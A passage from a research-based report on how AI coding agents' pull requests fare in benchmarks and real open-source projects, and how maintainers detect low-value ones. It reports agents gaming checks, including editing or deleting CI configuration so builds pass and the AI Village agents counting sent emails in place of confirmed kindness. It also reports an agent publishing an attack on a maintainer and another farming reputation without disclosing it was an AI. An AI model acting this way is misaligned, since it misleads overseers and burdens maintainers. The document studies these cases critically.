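OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The best models had reached 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. If only 70% of those tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones.

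### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainer writes a rubric for each task and marks every criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Failing a blocker would stop a merge, for example because the change has a bug or touches files the agent should have left alone. A non-blocker might concern style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it scores the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies, so a mergeable but untidy change might get 80%.

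Ordinary tests check behaviour, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. Other checks limit which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may change. Another runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. The limits on files and lines are the most relevant to padding.

One task asks the agent to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users would see no difference, but if a maintainer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would move. The maintainer who wrote the rubric had made this a blocker for that reason.

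To test a rubric, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, then writes a valid but unusual one to check that the rubric doesn't reject it. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode passes wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. In the same announcement, they also give 81% as the reduction in all grading errors compared with "other leading benchmarks", so it is unclear what the figure measures.

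When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the next version of the benchmark gave zero to attempts that had unfairly consulted sources containing the solution, a practice similar to the lookups Jain found on SWE-bench Pro.

Cognition's public leaderboard now shows version 2.0 of its benchmark, which Epoch AI lists separately. Scores from different versions are not comparable, because a change in grading can lower a model's score even if its work is the same. In the first version, the leading model earned about half the available score. Cognition had designed the benchmark around what maintainers would merge, but had also designed it to be hard.

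Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It used Devin to look for weaknesses in the rubrics, and Devin is also one of the agent programs it runs the models in. It keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the grading harder for outsiders to check.

### Who merges agents' pull requests

Real projects make many more merge decisions than any benchmark, and their acceptance rates for agents' changes look fairly high. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025 with the same number that those developers made in the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent-written requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the merged requests, 54.9% of the agent-written ones and 58.5% of the human ones needed no revision.

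These developers already had other pull requests in the project. Watanabe and colleagues excluded 176 agent-written requests because they could not find enough human work by the same author to match them. The results therefore provide little evidence about strangers who send unsolicited changes, the group maintainers complain about most.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate from a larger sample, with projects merging 71% of 33,596 agent pull requests. The rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance work. An operator could probably get more merges by asking agents to write documentation, whether or not the project needed it.

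The rate also ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex, but this is a poor guide to which agent writes better code. Codex's requests come from the operator's account, while Copilot has a separate account. Among the performance fixes studied in *Merged, Not Measured*, operators merged 81% of the accepted Codex fixes themselves. Where GitHub recorded who merged an accepted Copilot fix, it was always an account other than the agent's.

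Operators often merge their own agent's work quickly. Of 306 such fixes, they merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those had no human comment. The owner of the audio project wavesurfer.js accepted a Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save the results of a calculation for reuse, but it never set one necessary value, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

Human developers also merge their own work, which complicates comparisons between agents and people. *Merged, Not Measured* compares 1,059 agent requests, almost all by Cognition's Devin, with 953 human ones in the same five projects:

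| Outcome | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 41% | 80% |
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

The 39-point difference in merge rates disappears when only merges by another person count. Many of the human authors merged their own requests without anyone's approval. Agents still received outside approval less often, but approval isn't a reliable measure of quality either. In one of the projects, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results in the prompt. Nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later a human developer proposed the same deletion, got approval in seven minutes and merged it seven minutes after that.

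*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent requests have no recorded human review. Some operators may have read the code before opening the request, which would leave no record. Other requests have reviews that only appear to be human. At crewAI, 220 of the 283 agent requests had a review that AI agents wrote and a maintainer's account posted.

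### Performance fixes that nobody measured

Changes meant to make a program faster are a good way to check whether a merge is evidence that a change works, because someone can run the old and new versions and compare their speed. The usual tests can't show whether the program got faster, since a slow program and a fast one produce the same output.

*Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. Of the fixes that projects had either accepted or rejected, they merged 57%, typically within about an hour. Only 15% of the fixes confined to one program file and 20% of the larger ones included a performance measurement. Fixes with measurements were no more likely to be accepted. Reviewers asked for a measurement in just 3% of the discussions that ended in rejection.

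The researchers tested 30 merged fixes by building each project with and without the fix, then timing the same operation repeatedly on small, medium and large amounts of data. On the largest, 18 fixes sped up the program as much as described, three sped it up by less, six made no meaningful difference and three slowed it down. Most of the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old code, so they were little help in identifying which fixes worked.

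Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed what the program did in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One altered a rate limiter, which temporarily blocks users who send too many requests. Once more than 1,024 users were active, the new version let blocked users back in.

The researchers chose fixes they could easily build and time. These tend to be small, and small gains often vanish in practice, so the failure rate may be higher in this sample than among merged fixes in general. They also reran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement, and only six came close enough to the claimed gain to count as reproduced. But they used a simpler method for these, so the two results don't establish whether maintainers had picked the better fixes. They also didn't rerun any human fixes for comparison.

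A performance fix that doesn't make anything faster has much the same effect as padding, even if the agent and its operator both meant to help, because the project gets more code to maintain and no benefit.

### Repairs after the merge

Sometimes a change is found to be bad only later, when somebody has to repair it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that fixed a recently merged one. They first collected fixes that were merged within 30 days of the original and edited at least one of the same files. An AI model then read each pair to decide whether the later request repaired something the earlier one had introduced. The researchers checked the model's decisions against human judgements.

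This second step removed most of the candidates. A later fix to the same files followed 22.9% of merged agent requests, but only 4.5% had a confirmed repair. In a period with data on both groups, the confirmed rates were 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for humans. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for humans', though this estimate is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The same agent that made the original change also opened about 70% of the repairs.

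The method misses repairs made after a month or as part of other work, so the true rates are probably higher. The measured rates also depend on somebody noticing the problem. An agent's change could go unrepaired because it works well or because nobody uses that part of the program.

The number of repairs an agent's changes later need is an especially poor measure of padding, because a corrected comma or a cache that stores nothing will never need repair. An agent that sent only trivial changes could have a better record than one that attempted difficult fixes.

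### Lack of skill, missing context or habit

A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents did poor work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of refused agent requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 unmerged requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful human attention and 23% duplicated other work. Faults in the code, mostly failed automated checks, accounted for 22%.

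*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that projects refused 46% of the bug fixes by four agents. In a sample of 306 refusals, 155 had a clear reason. Of those, 79 involved a problem with the implementation, a technical failure such as a failed check, or an agent that stopped working. Most of the rest had been inactive for too long or were passed over for another solution.

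The 35.7% figure is therefore better read as a minimum for agent failure. A maintainer who doesn't reply may be busy, or may think the request isn't worth a reply. Neil closed three correct typo fixes without comment, and a researcher looking only at those discussions would have had to record the reason as unknown. Padding is particularly likely to be recorded this way, since it often contains no error for a reviewer to point out.

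METR's study and FrontierCode avoid this problem because maintainers had to judge every change or write down their standards in advance. They also rule out the operator's motive as an explanation, because someone else chose the tasks and no operator was trying to raise a contribution count. The remaining explanations are that the agent lacks skill, doesn't know enough about the project, or habitually stops once the tests pass, which training on test results could encourage.

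Missing knowledge probably explains part of the gap. A newcomer to scikit-learn may also write a working fix that doesn't follow the project's conventions. But FrontierCode gives agents the project's written guidelines on testing and style, and the best models at its launch still failed many tasks. Some standards are unwritten, as in the warnings example, and an agent has to infer them from the existing code, which takes both knowledge and skill.

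A habit of satisfying tests would also produce METR's results, so the results don't show how much each cause contributed. Researchers could return each refused change to the agent with the maintainer's comments. If a comment about one convention was enough to fix the change, the agent probably lacked information. If the agent still couldn't produce an acceptable version after several rounds, lack of skill would be more likely. Researchers could also ask for mergeable code at the start. If that was enough, habit would be the likelier cause.

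## What agents send to real projects

METR and Cognition tested agents on tasks that other people had chosen. On GitHub, the agent or its operator picks the project and the problem, so an agent can send work that nobody needed. Researchers have counted large numbers of pull requests and read maintainers' comments on the ones they disliked. People have also traced the activity of a few agents that drew attention, and found out what their operators had asked for.

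### More pull requests and fewer merges

Afroz and colleagues collected 1.2 million pull requests sent to 294 popular GitHub projects from January 2023 to December 2025. To estimate how many would have arrived in 2025 without a surge in AI use, they fitted a Bayesian structural time series model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024. They used it to estimate the usual level and how much it varied, then projected that level through 2025. The estimated effect is the difference between the projection and the actual number. Across all contributors, the projection works out at about 7,600 requests a week, and about 8,200 arrived.

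| Contributors | Extra pull requests a week | Volume compared with projection | Merge rate compared with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.84% | −18.18% |

One-time contributors are people who sent one pull request or issue (a bug report or feature request) to a project. Their merge rate fell furthest, from a projected 50% or so to about 40%. But they sent only 25 of the extra pull requests each week, or roughly one per project every twelve weeks. About 95% of the increase came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once, though some of them may be operators whose agents sent several pull requests to one project.

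The method can't show that AI caused these changes, because Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used it. They chose the start of 2025 as the cut-off because maintainers' complaints had converged on that year. Anything else that changed in 2025, including GitHub's own growth, could produce the same gap. A comparison group of projects unaffected by AI would help separate the causes, but no natural group existed because the tools became available to everyone at about the same time.

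One large project can also move the total. Weekly requests to Kibana, a data-dashboard program from the company Elastic, rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 equals about a third of the total estimated excess. Because Kibana is a commercial product, Elastic employees may have sent many of the additional requests.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no significant effect on pull requests, which makes it less likely that the 2025 result merely continued an older trend. They did find a significant effect on issues, so their results for issues are less reliable. There were 8% fewer issues in 2025 than projected, although the researchers had expected a rise.

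The merge rate may have fallen because strangers sent worse work or because maintainers became less willing to accept it. One maintainer told the researchers, "If it looks like it is AI-generated, we will just close the PR". The overall merge rate fell by less than the rate for either group, even though the mix of the two groups hardly changed. The three figures come from separate projections, and this mismatch suggests they are only approximate.

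The study offers little evidence about motive. Afroz and colleagues sorted by theme 205 passages from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors. Only 19 concerned incentives such as padding a CV, and just one of those came from the mentors, who supplied 89 of the passages. The mentors deal with newcomers directly and wrote far more about the volume and quality of what they received. But they see only the request and may not know why someone sent it.

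### What maintainers label as slop

Raskin and colleagues studied the content of unwanted pull requests. They searched 10,000 popular projects for requests with a term such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label, up to the end of July 2026. Maintainers often rename a request this way before closing it. After removing 173 false matches, the researchers had 1,786 requests from 1,074 accounts, in only 76 of the projects.

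The typical flagged request is small, with a median of 33 lines added, two lines deleted and two files changed. A collection of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools has the same median number of files and commits. A few very large flagged requests pulled the average up to more than 1,400 added lines. Of the flagged requests, 94.1% added more lines than they removed. New features and tests also add lines, and the study has no matching figure for ordinary requests, so this doesn't establish that the flagged requests were bloated.

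Projects merged only 11 of the flagged requests (0.6%), compared with about 85% in the older collection. The way the researchers found the requests made a low rate almost inevitable, since a maintainer who labels something "slop" has usually decided to refuse it. The dataset would not include AI-written work that a maintainer liked, so the 0.6% does not measure how often agents' work succeeds.

The search misses the many maintainers who close unwanted requests without using the word "slop", so 76 projects is a minimum. The number of flagged requests rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, but some of that growth must come from the spread of the term. Hugging Face's Transformers, a machine-learning library, and Click, which helps programmers write command-line tools, together accounted for about 42% of the flagged requests. The median affected project had four or five flagged requests.

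Two thirds of the flagged requests linked to an issue, so someone had apparently reported the problem the request was meant to solve. Not all of these issues were real. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues described a contributor who opened a nonsensical AI-written issue and then sent an AI-written fix that deleted large blocks of working code. Still, the figure suggests that most senders had at least pointed their agents at a project's list of open issues.

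### The reasons maintainers gave

Raskin and colleagues then read the discussions and recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each request, allowing more than one reason per request. The table groups the most informative reasons by what they suggest.

| What the reasons suggest | Reasons and number of times maintainers gave them |
|---|---|
| Little value | Pointless change (92), trivial fix (5) |
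| Wrong or confused work | Changes that made no sense (122), incorrect fix (64), inconsistent changes (49), failed build (42) |
| Failure to look at existing work | Duplicate request (76), problem already fixed (18), issue assigned to someone else or still under discussion (15) |
| An imaginary problem or unrequested feature | Speculative change (46) |
| Unchecked work | Insufficient verification (67) |
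| Nothing about the change's value | Broke the AI policy (141), looked AI-generated (117), broke other guidelines (88), author's profile (82) |
| Nothing | No reason given (439) |

The reasons in the first row are the clearest signs of padding. They cover reformatting, corrected typos like the ones Neil received, and changes to code that the project was already abandoning. Together they make up about 8% of the 1,161 reasons maintainers gave. Wrong or confused work makes up about 24%, so by this measure maintainers complained about bad changes roughly three times as often as unnecessary ones.

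Insufficient verification means that the sender provided no test, screenshot or other evidence that the change worked, which leaves the checking to the maintainer. It doesn't imply padding, because a beginner who trusts the agent would skip this step, as would an operator who wants volume. Speculative changes are also ambiguous. Some fixed a fault that a code scanner had reported but that could never occur in practice, much like the unlikely combinations of options in reports to curl. The agent may have been unable to tell that the fault could never occur.

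A few cases resemble the shortcuts that models learn in training. One pull request to Transformers edited the file that controls the automated checks. Another, to the monitoring tool Uptime Kuma, removed the checks' configuration so that the build would pass. Raskin and colleagues see such changes as a possible sign that the operator had lost control of the agent.

Direct evidence of the operator's motive is rarer still. In 13 cases, maintainers objected that someone was using the project for a personal purpose, such as trying out an AI tool or advertising a service.

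Raskin and colleagues write that most requests received no explanation, but they counted only 439 such requests among the 1,779 they coded, about a quarter, and 339 of the 439 came from the two largest projects. They suspect that maintainers were tired of explaining, though some may follow a policy of not replying. These requests, like others refused without explanation, could include a lot of padding. So could those refused for reasons such as "looks AI-generated", so the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how much of the slop is padding.

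### An agent that used merged changes as credentials

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender described itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to work on his open issues. It cited at least six merged pull requests to OpenClaw, a program that lets people run their own AI agents.

Lawson works for the security company Socket, which looked into the AI agent's GitHub account. Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* reports that the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks of joining GitHub. Several major projects, including the development tool Nx, merged its changes. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that 23 commits had reached 22 projects. The GitHub profile did not mention that the account belonged to an AI.

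The agent also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw. Socket concluded that the agent was farming reputation by building a record of accepted work. Like OpenSSF before it, Socket was mainly worried about attacks. The attacker who put a back door into the compression software XZ Utils in 2024 had first spent years earning the maintainers' trust, and an agent might earn that trust in weeks.

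Human reviewers had accepted the merged changes, and Socket acknowledged that they had improved the projects. But an agent that sends barely more than one request to each project is spreading its work the way someone would who wanted well-known names on a CV. At the time of the count, the other 73 projects had merged none of its changes, and their maintainers still had its requests to deal with.

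The advertising suggests that a person is trying to make money, since the agent has no use for it. Nobody has published the agent's instructions, so it isn't clear who thought of using pull requests as credentials. The operator may have asked for merged changes in famous projects, or only for customers, leaving the agent to find a method.

Openflows' *ContribAI* (2026) describes a ready-made program that searches for projects, looks for possible improvements, writes the changes and opens the pull requests. Operators can run it without having used the software it changes or noticed anything wrong with that software.

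### The refused change at Matplotlib

Another OpenClaw agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, became much better known that month. It sent a pull request to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes its complaint that he had refused the code "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything".

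The request answered an issue that Shambaugh had written himself. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found a small way to speed up the library, measured it and described the solution. This took him longer than making the change would have. He had set the task aside so that a newcomer could learn from it, and Matplotlib also required a human to be involved in new contributions. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine and wasn't worth merging from anyone.

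The agent had therefore done what a maintainer's issue asked for, but the result was of no use to the project. The agent either did not consider the purpose of the "good first issue" label or did not act on it, and nobody yet knew that the speed-up was a bad idea. Neither poor code nor an attempt to raise a contribution count was the cause.

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. According to the statement that Shambaugh published, the agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests, as a kind of "social experiment". The operator had also told it to blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". A file on the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and not a "slop programmer", and included an instruction not to back down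 when it was right.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Activity records support the first possibility, since they show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. But the operator's account is unverified, and the agent itself may have added some of the combative lines to the personality file.

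Whoever was responsible for the attack, the operator had chosen pull requests as the agent's output. The statement mentions no target or reward. The agent decided which projects to approach, and it kept sending changes to other projects after the dispute. Someone padding a profile would have little reason to spend time on a public quarrel over one small change when hundreds of other projects were available, although an agent can write 1,100 words with almost no effort.

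### An agent on Wikipedia

In early March 2026, an AI agent using the account TomWikiAssist began creating Wikipedia articles. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent's operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a later blog post in which the agent said it had chosen the subjects, which included two methods of making AI safer and Long Bets, a site for wagers about the distant future.

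Volunteers who review every new article recognised the style as AI-generated. When they asked about it, the account replied that it was an agent built on Claude. Wikipedia's rules already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch, so an editor blocked it. On its blog, the agent called the block fair because it had been "editing at scale" without approval, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*.

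The agent also posted complaints about the editors who had questioned it, though these may not have been entirely its own work. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how editors had silenced the agent with a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding. The string had no effect when they tried it again a week later, and one editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between.

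The Wikipedian considered the article on Long Bets competent, though not good enough to get past an expert. Wikipedia has since replaced it with a redirect to another page. The operator had no apparent reward, and the articles were not trivial. The agent's output looks more like the work of an enthusiastic newcomer who hasn't read the rules than like padding. Although the agent described itself as editing at scale, The Wikipedian reports that it edited at a human's pace and volume, which rules written for high-speed bots were not designed to catch. Editors reported a second suspected agent on 19 March. It used home internet connections to hide its location and ignored editors' warnings, so nothing is known about its purpose.

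### Acts of kindness in the AI Village

The clearest record of what agents do when given a target comes from the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. Its agents each have a computer and an email account, and share a group chat. In December 2025, the organisers told ten of them to do as many acts of kindness as they could in a week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

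The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers and counted the emails. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the logs to reconstruct how one agent sent an email that infuriated Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Claude Opus 4.5 found an address for him in the records of a GitHub project, wrote and sent the message over several short sessions, checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59, and declared the act complete.

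AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives a running total of 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this summary, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop" to the email he received.

Both the operator and the agents contributed to this outcome. The organisers had asked for quantity, but they had also set a condition that would have excluded nearly all of the emails. The agents kept the count but replaced the condition with proof that a message had been sent, which they could provide on their own. This is reward hacking in the sense that applies to people, although nobody was training the agents on the count. The agents may also have had no good way to get confirmations, since most strangers don't reply to unexpected praise.

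When the organisers banned unsolicited emails, the agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. The organisers banned those too, and the agents spent the rest of the day writing an internal guide to considerate kindness and building a web form where people could ask for help. The organisers had not withdrawn the goal, so the agents reasonably kept looking for ways to pursue it, but maintainers were about to receive pull requests made mainly as acts of kindness.

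The agents have also produced large amounts of unneeded work when nobody asked for quantity. In September 2025 they were supposed to debate one another but switched to documenting bugs in their software, even though an organiser repeatedly told them to focus on the debates. AI Digest reports that 48% of these bugs could not be reproduced. In a later fundraising campaign, Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the campaign raised $510, compared with about $2,000 a year earlier.

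No operator had asked for bug reports or comments, so these episodes are better evidence than the emails are that agents tend to generate activity on their own. They don't show why. The agents mistook their own misclicks for bugs, which is a failure of ability, and an agent that can't persuade people to donate may fall back on something it can do. Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to reduced human interest and warns that the Village is not a controlled experiment.

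### Maintainers who welcome the help

Some maintainers have come to like AI-assisted contributions. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to his project, a library for building terminal programs. The early AI-written fixes he saw treated symptoms and weren't worth merging. He found many of them in people's own copies of the code, never submitted to the project, including one where somebody had apparently set an agent to fix every open issue.

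Over the past year, de Icaza writes, the fixes have mostly become roughly right. Users who once sent only a bug report now send a patch with it. He values these patches because each one comes from a problem somebody had while using the library. People who need a fix have a reason to check that it works, which may be the main difference between his experience and that of maintainers whose contributors come for credentials.

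His contributors' agents still tend to take "the shortest path to make a test pass" without considering the rest of the library. To compensate, he pays for Claude and ChatGPT to review each request before he reads it, and he sometimes finishes the work himself. He also complains of "Promptsplainers", people who paste a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and paste back its reply, and even a few of them are enough to enrage the maintainer.

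De Icaza himself sent the game engine Godot a small fix that his team had already tested in its own product. He disclosed that he had used AI, and the project refused the fix under its AI rules. If a maintainer had labelled it slop, a fix like this could appear among the 141 AI-policy violations in Raskin and colleagues' data, even if it was useful.

Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents judged about one pull request in four to be low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. The survey can't show how much of the work is bad, because the question groups low-quality requests with AI-generated ones, and most of the requests that de Icaza is grateful for would count as AI-generated.

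Maintainers of large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and worried most about burnout, while those of smaller projects still worried most about code quality. Most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part, but more said newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less. People who use AI estimated that it halves the time they spend writing code and cuts reviewing time by over 40%, with smaller savings on harder tasks.

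Six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before sending it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. About one in five said they never mention that they used AI. These answers don't necessarily conflict with what maintainers see. If nine careful people send one request each and one careless person sends three, a quarter of the requests are careless. Careless contributors are also less likely to answer a survey about open source.

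### Comparing agents' contributions with human padding

People who gamed contribution counts usually made tiny changes, repeated them across unrelated projects and ignored the problems that users had reported. Requests that maintainers flag as slop, by contrast, are about as large as ordinary ones, and two thirds of them refer to an issue. Kai Gritun repeated changes across unrelated projects, but most of the accounts in Raskin and colleagues' data have only one flagged request each. Some of those accounts may have sent many more that nobody labelled.

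This does not mean that their operators had better motives. A person who wanted a Hacktoberfest T-shirt edited a README because it took less effort than fixing a bug. An operator saves very little effort by asking an agent for a typo fix instead of a 33-line repair, and repairing a known problem is more impressive. Someone who wanted merged pull requests for a CV would therefore have good reason to send an agent to the list of open issues. Small changes are a sign of padding only when larger ones take the contributor more effort.

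The dates also do little to link the requests to a particular reward. Maintainers flagged 50 requests from October 2025, when Hacktoberfest normally takes place, and only 36 from the following two months combined. The event may have contributed to the October total, but the numbers are small and nobody has traced the requests to participants. The much larger totals from May to July 2026 came when Hacktoberfest was not running.

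## Detecting low-value contributions

Agents can produce large padding changes as well as small ones, so many projects look for signs of AI instead of relying on size. But AI use doesn't show whether a change is worth having. De Icaza used AI for the Godot fix that his team had already tested in its own product, while the people who edited README files for a T-shirt didn't need AI.

It can also be impossible to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a contribution. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code, and the commits didn't show who was right. The maintainer could have refused the pull request because of its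 size, without knowing who wrote it.

### Disclosure rules

The easiest method is to ask contributors to disclose AI use, which a project's policy may require. Maintainers may also look for the signature that some agents add to a commit. Raskin and colleagues found that contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of the pull requests flagged as slop, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. These figures cover only flagged pull requests, so contributors in general may disclose AI use more often.

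A missing signature doesn't prove that a contributor hid their use of an agent. Claude Code lets users replace the text it adds to commits, and Cursor lets them turn its signature off. Horikawa and colleagues note that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A contributor may therefore not know whether a signature is there.

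Disclosure rules also depend on the honesty of the people they are meant to restrain. If a project closes every request that discloses AI use, careful contributors who follow the rule lose their work, while those who hide their AI use may not. People submitting reports to curl learned this within three or four reports.

### Fingerprints of particular agents

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a program to tell five known agents apart by patterns in their contributions. It reached an F1 score of 97.2%, which combines the share of its identifications that were right with the share of each agent's contributions it found. The program only had to choose among agents, so this score doesn't measure how well it could detect whether an agent was involved at all, which is what a maintainer wants to know.

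Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026) scored 0.89 at telling agents from people on a balanced sample with explicit signatures removed. Nearly all the evidence came from how agents describe their work rather than from the code itself. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests began with a commit called "Initial plan".

Real projects contain unequal numbers of human and agent commits. Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 2.7 million commits, of which agents had signed 5.9%. The best detector found half of the agents' commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged were theirs. Human commits outnumbered agent commits by 16 to one, so although the detector wrongly flagged only about 6% of them, its false flags outnumbered its correct ones. The detector probably performs somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the researchers had to count unsigned agent commits as human.

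The detectors relied mainly on long messages and large changes. In a typical project, the median commit message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. Given one commit by Claude Code and one by a person, the best detector ranked Claude Code's as more suspicious 86% of the time. This fell to 60% when the two commits were similar in size, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator could therefore avoid detection by asking the agent for short messages, and people who write long explanations of their work look more like agents.

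The same kind of detector did little better than guessing on Claude Code when its training data contained no examples from that agent. Another detector's performance on Copilot fell sharply within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits carried a standard template. Horikawa and colleagues suggest using the detectors' scores to decide which contributions to review first, not to establish who wrote them.

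### The sender's account

Projects also examine the account behind a request. In Hugging Face's Transformers, a bot flags accounts that are new or have copied unusually many projects within 24 hours. But maintainers usually make this judgement themselves, and Raskin and colleagues found only 12 requests where a bot cited the author's profile.

Checking account age and request volume would have easily caught Kai Gritun, which opened 103 pull requests in its first two weeks on GitHub. It would have missed Neil's contributor, whose account was at least seven years old and had sent him only three requests. In Raskin and colleagues' data, one account had 52 flagged requests but most had only one, so a rate limit would probably miss most senders. Filtering out new accounts would also exclude many honest newcomers.

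Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, built statistical models of which pull requests projects merge. Information about the submitter supplied 69% of the explanatory power for human requests and 76% for agents' requests. That information includes whether the submitter also merged the request, as happened for 58% of merged human requests and 78% of merged agent requests. Strangers can't merge their own requests, so the 69% and 76% figures are weak evidence that a stranger's profile predicts the value of a contribution.

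### AI reviewers as a first filter

An AI reviewer reads a change and its description, then comments or gives a verdict before a person reviews it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot Reviewer were merged at a rate about 4% higher than others, but the rate was 21.5% lower for bot-written requests that it reviewed. Maintainers may be more reluctant to merge a bot's work, so the lower rate doesn't establish that Copilot correctly identified the bad requests.

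*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared an AI judge's decisions with people's on whether a pull request contained the right kind of evidence for its changes, such as an integration test for a changed interface. The target was 80% agreement with human labels on 25 requests, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%, depending on the kind of evidence. The two human raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so the low scores may partly reflect an unclear question.

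The judge was also inconsistent. When it assessed the same 19 requests three times with identical instructions, a quarter of its verdicts changed between runs. A simple check for test files gave the same result every time, but it could not detect whether a test it found exercised the changed code. Dautovi and Wu conclude that the AI judge's scores partly reflected how a request was presented. They used one openly available model, and a stronger one might do better. An AI reviewer's comments are safer to use than its overall verdict because a maintainer can check the specific faults they describe.

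### Demands for proof of testing

Some projects ask contributors to show that they tried the change. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that can close a pull request that lacks such proof and ask for a screenshot or video. This makes the contributor do some of the checking, and a person who has tested the change can comply quickly.

Evidence in a pull request's description is easy to invent, as the fake debugger output sent to curl showed. A test that the project can run itself is better evidence, but agents often don't supply one. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 50.4% of agents' pull requests that changed program code didn't change any tests. When agents changed both, the tests ran additional lines of the agent's own change in only 35.9% of Java pull requests and 22.5% of Python ones. Some of the Python tests ran different code instead.

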